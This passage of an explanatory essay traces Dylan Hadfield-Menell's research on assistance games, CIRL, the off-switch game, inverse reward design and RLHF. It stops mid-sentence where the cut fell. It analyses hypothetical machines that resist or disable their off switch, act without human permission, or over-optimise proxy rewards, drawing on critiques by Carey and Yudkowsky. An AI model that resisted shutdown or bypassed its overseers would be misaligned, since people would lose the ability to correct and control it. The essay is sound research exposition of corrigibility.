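# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's influence through his co-authors, his students and the Algorithmic Alignment Group

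## Who is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and how did assistance games reach Stuart Russell's "Human Compatible"?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals of their users and of society. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, advised by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a well-known AI textbook. He joined the MIT faculty the same year. His MIT page lists him as an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science, and he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Much of his Berkeley research concerned assistance games, models in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's goal but the machine has to learn what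 that goal is.

Assistance games reached a wide readership through *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book for general readers about keeping control of advanced AI. Russell made them the core of his proposal. The book is an obvious place to look for Hadfield-Menell's influence, but it is awkward evidence because Russell supervised and co-wrote Hadfield-Menell's research on assistance games.

### Learning a goal from behaviour

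Designers usually tell an AI system what to do through a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the system tries to make that number as large as it can. Writing a good rule is harder than it looks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan may be to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

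Inverse reinforcement learning offers a way around writing the rule by hand. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and produces behaviour. The inverse version starts with behaviour and works out the reward function that someone is pursuing. Russell traces his own interest in it to early 1997, when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one and did not know what reward real insects were maximising. Walking to the supermarket over sloping, uneven ground, he noticed his own gait changing and realised that they had the problem backwards. They already had the behaviour, and the reward was the thing to find. He published the idea in 1998. (Economists had been doing something similar since the late 1970s, which he did not know at the time.)

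In its probabilistic form, the method begins with a prior, which is the set of probabilities the machine gives to each possible goal before it sees any evidence. In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie watches a woman called Harriet accept a window seat on a plane without checking whether an aisle seat is free. Robbie cannot be sure what she likes, but it should now assign a lower probability to her caring a lot about aisle seats.

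Inverse reinforcement learning is not quite enough for a machine that is supposed to help. A robot that watches someone's morning routine might learn to want coffee for itself, but that is easy to fix by having the robot attach the preference to the person. A deeper difficulty is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she were alone, doing the task as efficiently as possible. When people know that a learner is watching, they explain, slow down and point out where the spare coffee is.

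### Two players, one reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, models the observer as well as the person being observed, as a game between a robot and a human. At each step both see the state of the world and choose an action, and the next state depends on both choices. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, at the start of the game. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches her act. The human also knows this prior. An optimal solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

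Because the human and the robot share one reward, both gain when the robot knows more about θ. Teaching and asking questions can therefore arise in the solution without anyone instructing the human to teach or the robot to learn.

The paper also shows that CIRL is exponentially easier to solve than general cooperative games in which each player has private information, which are extremely hard. In CIRL, θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can convert the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. The robot's current probabilities over θ then summarise everything it needs from the history of play. The converted problem can still be very hard to solve.

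### Why the human should teach

A toy example from the paper shows how a human can benefit from teaching a robot what she wants. Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, give the values in dollars. The human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ = 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, so she is nearly indifferent between them. The robot's prior makes every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

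If she takes the best immediate option, she makes two staples. A robot using plain inverse reinforcement learning infers only that she prefers staples, so θ is below 0.5. It then estimates θ as 0.25, the average of the remaining values. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth $67.50 and 50 of each are worth only $50, so it makes 90 staples. They are actually worth $45.90 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have given up two cents immediately but shown the robot that she hardly minds which it makes.

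| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

How the robot should read her move depends on when she would make it, which in turn depends on how the robot will read it. In the notes to his book, Russell resolves this circularity by letting each player respond to the other in turn. The process starts with a human who makes one paperclip and one staple only when she is exactly indifferent. The robot answers that move with 50 of each. Given that answer, making one of each brings her 51 in total, against 92(1 − θ) for making only staples and 92θ for making only paperclips. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's best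 replies stay the same after this change, so neither player can gain by deviating and the process stops.

The robot never learns the exact value of θ, but it learns enough to choose almost as it would if it had. For θ just outside the two cut-offs, it falls short by at most 11 cents. The book uses the same game with prices of 45¢ and 55¢, where the advantage of teaching shrinks to 40 cents ($51.00 against $50.60).

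Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task on a grid. One teacher went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. The other chose a route meant to show the robot where all the rewards were. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot that learned from the first teacher fell short of the ideal score by an average of 11.3 when the reward had three components and 16.1 when it had ten. With the second teacher, the average shortfalls were 0.2 and 4.3. Both teachers were programs, and the second knew which learning algorithm the robot was running, so the results are evidence about what a good teacher would do, not how ordinary people behave.

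### The off-switch game

The best-known application of the model concerns shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being turned off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make this point in *The Off-Switch Game* with Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to add tolerance of shutdown to a given goal, but at best they obtained a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

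The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. Without consulting her, then, the best it can get is the larger of E[U] and 0. Now suppose that it waits and that she is rational. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so the outcome is worth max(U, 0) whatever U turns out to be. Before she decides, the robot values waiting at E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least U and also at least 0, and taking averages preserves both inequalities:

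E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, because the robot gets information from her choice. This is a version of an older theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

In the book, Russell gives an example in which Robbie is considering booking Harriet an expensive hotel. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Robbie waits, there is a 40 percent chance that she dislikes the plan and stops it, which is worth 0, and a 60 percent chance that she approves it, which is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 18. The extra 8 comes from Harriet preventing a 40 percent chance of losing 20 on average.

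This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the robot, Robbie, is uncertain about U, because it would gain nothing by asking if it already knew U. The second is that the human's choice depends on U. If Robbie models the off switch as tripping at random, its expected payoff from waiting is a weighted average of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

Real people's judgement falls somewhere between perfect and random. Suppose that Harriet makes the wrong choice a fixed fraction ε of the time. Waiting is then worth 18 − 26ε, and Robbie does better by booking without her once ε exceeds about 31 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then σ² multiplied by a measure of how strongly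 the human's decision responds to U, minus |μ| multiplied by the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and generally less when the human makes more mistakes. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants performs worse, so designers should not simply make it as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the loss in performance grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. The authors also note that in their model the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If it had others, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide for itself.

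### The three principles

*Human Compatible* sets out the same structure in words, as three principles for beneficial machines that each have a counterpart in CIRL. The first is that the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. In CIRL, the robot likewise has no payoff apart from the reward it shares with the human. The second is that the machine should be uncertain at first about those preferences, which corresponds to the hidden θ and the prior. The third is that human behaviour should be the ultimate source of information about them, just as the robot learns θ by watching the human. Russell himself writes that assistance games "instantiate" the three principles.

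The principles, however, concern everyone's preferences about entire futures, while the 2016 model, CIRL, has one person who has a fixed goal and knows it. Russell acknowledges this gap. He compares the rational human in the theorems to the perfectly rigid beam in an engineering calculation, adds that the human case is probably much worse, and calls "provably beneficial" an aspiration, not a promise. Even in the simple model, the assurance can fail if the robot's prior leaves out what the person really wants.

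### How much of this is Hadfield-Menell's?

Russell's book draws on the joint papers. Two years before it came out, Russell (2017) presented CIRL and the off-switch theorem in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* as joint work with Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Dragan, Abbeel and Tom Griffiths. In the book's acknowledgments, Russell says he developed its main technical ideas with members of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and he names six people in particular, including Hadfield-Menell. In the endnotes, he cites the CIRL paper for the original name of assistance games and refers readers to the off-switch paper for a fuller analysis.

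Russell's later essays follow the same pattern. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he cites the CIRL paper for the claim that, under certain assumptions about the prior, a robot solving an assistance game will not leave people worse off on average. He cites the off-switch paper for the incentive to accept shutdown, and his own papers of 1998 and 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which restates the three principles, has much the same citations.

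It is much harder to show that Hadfield-Menell changed Russell's mind. Russell writes that by 2013, three years before the CIRL paper, he was convinced that superhuman AI might be the most important question facing humanity. He had been working on inverse reinforcement learning since the late 1990s. Abbeel had used it to teach model helicopters aerobatics, and Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that onlookers understand its intention, which is close to the idea of an action that teaches. Outside the group, Alan Fern and colleagues had already published a model of a digital assistant that must infer its user's goal, which the CIRL paper treats as a special case. CIRL added a human who acts strategically, knowing that the robot will learn from her.

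Hadfield-Menell is the first author of both papers, which in this field usually means he did most of the work. Neither paper lists individual contributions. It seems likely that he led the work of turning a line of thought Russell was already pursuing into definitions and theorems, and that the book then brought this joint work to a much larger audience. That is a substantial contribution, but it does not make him the source of the book's argument.

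### A new model for AI, or a way to analyse it?

The two men have also described the purpose of the work differently. Russell sees assistance games as the basis of a "new model for AI". He wants researchers to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and the rest of the field without the assumption that the machine knows its objective. In his slides, he says that this "isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI".

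Hadfield-Menell was more cautious in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on research into existential risk from AI. He called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, a way to state assumptions about people and machines precisely and study what follows from them. He said that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because a machine powerful enough to be dangerous would have to keep track of its uncertainty about human goals far better than current methods of inference allowed. He saw the models as a guide to which research was worth doing, above all on estimating uncertainty about what people want, rather than as a recipe for building safe systems.

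Russell and Hadfield-Menell use the terms slightly differently. Russell's essays treat "assistance game" as the later name for a CIRL game. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is only the simplest member of a larger family, and that the real situation involves many people, changing goals and a great deal of missing information.

The contrast is only partial, because Hadfield-Menell also put his name to the more ambitious version. The 2016 paper closes with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". In 2021 he still saw practical value in systems built this way. A company like Facebook has to steer its recommender system largely by what it can measure, such as users' behaviour, and he thought work on assistance games could let it express richer goals for what to recommend. He also thought a system designed as one side of an assistance game would operate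 on the assumption that people would keep supervising and correcting it after release, rather than that its training was finished.

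## What did his Berkeley co-authors add, and what happens when the machine's model is wrong?

CIRL and the off-switch game assume that the robot's prior includes the true goal, that the human already knows that goal, and that the human knows at least as much about the situation as the robot does. Over the next few years, Hadfield-Menell and other Berkeley researchers dropped some of these assumptions, usually one per paper, and critics challenged others. Much of this work concerns misspecification, an error in the machine's model of the person or of the possible goals.

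### When the written reward is only a clue

Designers usually test a reward function in a few settings and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the resulting function as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas standard reinforcement learning treats it as the definition of what the designer wants in every setting. The written reward is a proxy objective, a stand-in that leaves out some of what the designer wants. The robot has to work out which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one for those settings.

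In their example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training environment contains only grass, dirt and the target, so she doesn't think to penalise lava. A robot that optimises her reward as written may later drive straight through lava.

To do better, the robot needs a model of how Alice came to write what she wrote. Each route has a list of features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a candidate for the true weights, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true standard:

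P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

The number β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards Alice could have written. No route in the training environment touches lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the fraction, and the robot learns something about grass from Alice's reward but nothing about lava.

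A robot that maximised its average reward over all the candidates would behave as if the average were the truth, and could still drive into lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. On test maps where 5 percent of the squares were lava, this robot drove into lava less often than one that took its stated reward literally, even when lava appeared only as an unfamiliar pattern across 50 sensor readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

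The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one in training. The authors expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, developed this idea. Its system asks the designer to compare reward functions and picks the comparisons it should learn most from, and it substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. Neither version can be expected to work if the robot's prior includes nothing close to the true reward.

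### When orders are mistaken

The off-switch game covers a single decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or not. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, mostly when the options are close in value. The robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far. The paper measures success by the "autonomy advantage", the extra reward the robot earns by acting on its own estimate of her preferences instead of following orders.

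If the robot's model is correct, the best policy does at least as well on average as always obeying, because the robot can always carry out the order and departs from it only when the evidence from all the orders together favours something else. Blind obedience is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when it is the best choice available. An error-prone human eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot also takes longer to learn from her.

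A misspecified model can reverse the result. In simulations, Milli and colleagues omitted some features the human cared about from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes served its owner worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features had a much milder effect, and the robot obeyed more than necessary but still served its owner better than a purely obedient one. The authors conclude that designers should err towards including too many features and, for now, towards obedience.

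They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is too small. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood chooses the ones that make the orders it has received most probable. It should agree with nearly any first order, because some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. The robot can therefore obey ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this helped the robot with missing features and did not hurt the correctly specified one in the long run.

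### Does a wrong belief defeat the off switch?

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) applies the same worry to shutdown, using small games in which a programmer may have made an error. In one, the human's goal θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and computes 2 + 52θ instead. That robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no information from the human can change its choice. In 5 percent of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and she loses 50. Those losses average 2.5 across all games, more than she can ever win in one. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no reason to respect it.

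The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct, given its evidence. Carey argues that people want an off switch precisely for the occasions when something like that has gone wrong.

Suppose the designers hard-wire the robot to obey shutdown. The human can then ask for the safe action, stop any robot that ignores her, and get an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding it for accepting shutdown doesn't solve the problem either, since too large a reward makes even the sound robots switch themselves off. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. He also found a flaw in the check proposed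 by Milli and colleagues. A robot whose model treats two different actions as the same can predict the human's orders perfectly and still carry out the worse action every time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a different objection in *The problem of fully updated deference*. An uncertain machine defers because people know something about its goal that it does not. It might do better still by staying on, learning everything it can by watching them, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has nothing left to learn, any remaining uncertainty averages out and the machine acts as though it had a fixed goal. If that goal is the wrong one, it has the usual reason to resist shutdown, and a machine that foresees all this has a reason to resist now. (The off-switch paper had itself raised this possibility.)

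Scott Alexander illustrates the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He imagines a machine that has concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, but it can ask them, so this uncertainty gives it no reason to let them switch it off.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers that a machine should never give any possible goal a probability of zero. Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, discusses this answer in a newsletter issue about the book. The machine could start with a few simple hypotheses about what people want and widen the set whenever they explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thinks that both objections matter only when the machine's beliefs about the reward are wrong. If those beliefs are right, a machine with nothing left to learn already knows that people don't want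 to be killed. Anyone worried by the objections has to believe that designers cannot write down even a reasonable prior, which he calls "quite a strong claim". He adds that widening the set may take too much computation and that it is unclear how the method would handle preferences that change over time.

The zero-probability rule helps when the prior would otherwise omit the true goal, and the simulations with extra features give limited support for this. As it stands, the rule does not deal with Carey's example, in which the robot has the right prior over θ but the wrong formula for converting θ into reward. The rule would also have to cover possible errors in that formula and in the robot's assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their goals.

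A machine may fail to find the true goal even if its prior includes it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a robot that interprets a person's action as if she were acting alone. If the action is optimal under two goals, seeing it cannot make the robot certain which one is true, however rational it assumes she is. If it is the only optimal action under each goal, the robot's probabilities for the two goals don't change at all. This is one reason teaching matters in CIRL.

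Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the objection in an exchange that Alexander published. Russell argued that getting machines to look for human values is real progress, just as writing a square-root algorithm is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule arrives at the wrong goal, having learned it doesn't make the machine any easier to switch off. Russell maintained that the machine would let itself be switched off. They seem to me to disagree mostly about how good the first prior and learning rule are likely to be, which the off-switch theorem cannot settle.

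### When the human sees less than the machine

All of these objections depend on the machine being wrong about something. A later CHAI paper, co-written by Russell but not by Hadfield-Menell, shows that deference can fail even when the machine is not wrong. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drops the assumption that the human can see everything the robot sees.

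In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

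If the robot always waits for permission, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, which gives them an expected payoff of 1. They do better if the robot waits only when the code is modern and runs legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome with legacy code is a loss of 1. This arrangement raises the expected payoff to 1.75 and is the only optimal one. The robot therefore sometimes acts without the human's permission, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goal.

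If the human knows everything the robot knows, there is always an optimal arrangement in which the robot defers. In intermediate cases, giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often, as can letting them exchange a limited number of messages. The human benefits from being bypassed in the model, but in practice she would struggle to tell a robot that bypasses her for good reasons from one with Carey's sign error.

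### When the proxy never changes

In *Inverse Reward Design*, the robot doubts the reward it receives. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens if it does not. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so she cannot have as much of everything as she likes. She gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

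The main theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any continuous proxy that increases with its attributes eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is and whatever algorithm the robot uses. If the first condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy. Given some technical assumptions, steadily diminishing returns to every attribute are enough to satisfy the first condition.

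A simple example, not from the paper, shows the mechanism. Suppose utility is ln a + ln b, a + b = 10, and the proxy counts only a. Moving from (5, 5) to (9.99, 0.01) almost doubles the proxy, but utility falls from 3.22 to −2.30. If the robot had started at (2, 8), utility would have risen from 2.77 to 3.22 before falling, so the proxy would have looked good at first.

The paper's example is a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the proxy. Utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose.

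Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to limit the robot's impact by requiring it to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. This remedy can also leave little room for improvement. In the illustration, holding b at 5 would prevent the robot from doing anything, because a can rise only if b falls.

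The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. The new proxy should contain the attributes that matter most to her at that point, relative to the resources they use. At (2, 8) an extra unit of a is worth about four times as much as an extra unit of b, so a proxy that counts only a works well. At (5, 5) an extra unit of either is worth the same, so she should switch the robot off.

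This works only if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than she can react. Without the first assumption, the best she can guarantee is zero, by switching the robot off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in theory, but it requires both sets of assumptions. Updating also requires the robot to let her change its objective, and the authors refer back to the off-switch game for this.

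### When people are still finding out what they want

In all these models the human knows her own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption too. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the human suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the human sees what it pays.

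A robot that assumes the person already knows the best slot machine can leave them both permanently stuck on a bad one. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, this assumption made the robot's help worse than no help for nearly every type of learner. The learners that did best alone were not always the easiest to help. Staying with a machine after a win and switching after a loss is a poor strategy alone, but it lets the robot work out from each suggestion exactly what happened in the last round. When the robot understood this strategy, the pair did nearly as well as the best unassisted player. The learners were all programs, so it is unclear how well the results apply to people.

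### Influence and co-authorship

Several of these papers have first authors other than Hadfield-Menell, and joint authorship alone does not show who influenced whom. Shah gives the clearest testimony, writing that *Inverse Reward Design*, which he did not co-write, started him thinking about how much information a reward function carries, compared with how much researchers assume it does. He adds that this "probably influenced" his later work on inferring preferences from the state of the world, which relies on the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hadfield-Menell in 2021, has also said that conversations with Hadfield-Menell shaped his thinking.

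In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan, one of his advisers, says her move from hand-written rewards to learned ones was "really through my students", and names his work on CIRL as one example. Later research from Berkeley also builds on his. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) draws explicitly on *Inverse Reward Design*, though he co-authored the 2018 paper too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) cites *Inverse Reward Design* and thanks him for feedback.

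For his other co-authors, the record shows little more than collaboration. Chan went on to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Milli went to Meta, where she helped create the Community Alignment Dataset (2025), a large collection of data on which of several chatbot answers people in five countries preferred. It addresses whose preferences a system should learn when people disagree, a question the Berkeley models left out. The subject follows naturally from her work with Hadfield-Menell, but that is not evidence that he led her to it.

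## What does the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT work on?

The Berkeley models mostly described one person with one goal, and a machine given a list of possible goals in advance. Much of the work at MIT instead studies goals that develop during conversation, populations whose members disagree, and machines with separate interests. The Algorithmic Alignment Group says it aims to develop better concepts, algorithms and policies for making AI safer and more beneficial to society. Its home page lists value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy as interests. Hadfield-Menell's current summary places more emphasis on the internals of AI systems and the social structures needed to oversee them.

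The group still takes some of its basic terms from assistance games. In a *Community Perspective* interview for Schmidt Sciences, which funds part of the group's work, Hadfield-Menell said he usually measures safety against having no machine at all. At a minimum, a machine with a badly specified goal should leave people no worse off than they would be without it. He considers a machine beneficial if it is a good teammate in an assistance game.

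Rachel Ma has been a doctoral student in the group since September 2023. Phillip Christoffersen gives the group as his affiliation, and Rakshit Trivedi describes himself as a postdoctoral associate there who studies cooperative AI. Stewart Slocum, Andreas Haupt and Rui-Jie Yew each appear more than once on the group's *Research* page. Stephen Casper appears more often than they do, as an author of 20 of the 31 papers listed there for 2022 to 2025. He is now an assistant professor at Harvard, according to MATS, a research training programme. Hadfield-Menell's name usually comes last, as is customary for supervisors in this field. The papers are therefore good evidence of what he supports and supervises, but the ideas may well have started with the first authors.

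### Goals that emerge in conversation

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*) replaces CIRL's single fixed goal with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change as the person talks. Each goal is a phrase in ordinary language. In the paper's example, someone asks a shopping agent to buy cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12 people and, after the agent asks a question, rules out dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the agent satisfies.

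Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because there is no limit to the goals a person might express. A method called GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue) uses a language model to approximate a solution. After each exchange, the model proposes candidate sets of goals, including goals the user has only implied, and drops those that no longer fit the conversation.

GOOD then ranks the remaining sets. In the simpler version, the language model picks the most likely one. In the other version, it compares the sets two at a time, and GOOD adds two points to the winner's wins and two to the loser's losses. A tie counts as a win for both sets if both seem likely and as a loss for both if neither does. With α points won and β lost, a set's estimated success rate is α/(α + β). The agent treats a set as likely only if this rate is high and its variance is low. Six points won and two lost give a rate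 of 0.75, and so do 60 won and 20 lost, but the variance is much lower in the second case because there is more evidence. If no set meets both conditions, the agent can keep asking questions.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four authors, was closer to the Bayesian methods of Hadfield-Menell's Berkeley years. A language model played people with different goals, and the method used the resulting likelihoods to update the probability of each goal.

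Ma and colleagues first tested GOOD's ranking step alone, on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included the right answer in four different wordings, comparing pairs found it every time, while asking the model directly succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs succeeded only 33 percent of the time, about the same as the other methods. Ranking can't find a right answer that isn't among the candidates, which is a version of the old problem of the incomplete prior.

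In the next experiments, complete agents shopped for groceries, moved objects around a simulated home and wrote code. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, with modest overhead. The advantage was larger in the household and coding tasks than in the grocery task, where many different baskets would suit the same customer.

This evidence is fairly weak. The users were simulated, a language model did most of the grading, and "at least one version" gives GOOD more than one chance to win, though human raters broadly agreed with the automatic grader in a small check. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but the scoring rules penalised any agent without visible reasoning about goals, so the other agents had little chance of winning.

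### Ten to the power of 400 houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), a Berkeley team that included Russell and Dragan but not Hadfield-Menell, took a different approach to larger assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, they trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The human player can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant has to infer it from what the human does. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The pair gains a point for each correct action and loses one for each incorrect action.

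With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to build were mistakes. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network learns to predict the plan and the human's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated partner, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the partner's building actions from 200 to 158.

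The team also tested the assistant with people, who built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several of their comments described how the assistant responded to corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

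This is better evidence than the GOOD experiments that an assistance game can produce something people find useful. But the uncertainty is easier to handle, because every possible house is a grid of blocks of known types, so the designers could specify the form of the goal in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their approach to chatbots by using one language model to play a user with a hidden task and another to judge whether the assistant completed it.

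AssistanceZero builds on the 2016 CIRL model, but Hadfield-Menell took no part in the research. It is not quite independent evidence of his influence, since two of his CIRL co-authors were on the team and another member, Cassidy Laidlaw, had written a paper with him.

### How RLHF narrows a model's answers

Developers usually teach chatbots what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. Developers then train a reward model, which gives every answer y a score r(y), so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to maximise

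E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the chatbot in training and π_ref is the original model. The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show that the penalty meant to keep the model from straying too far also leads it to exaggerate majority preferences. Suppose that 80 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the original model gives each equally often. The reward model will score A higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4. The best policy under the formula weights each answer by exp(r/β), which makes A 4^(1/β) times as likely as B. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, the ratio is 4^10, or about a million to one, so the model almost never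 gives the answer that a fifth of people prefer.

The authors' remedy starts from the fact that the penalty combines two quantities:

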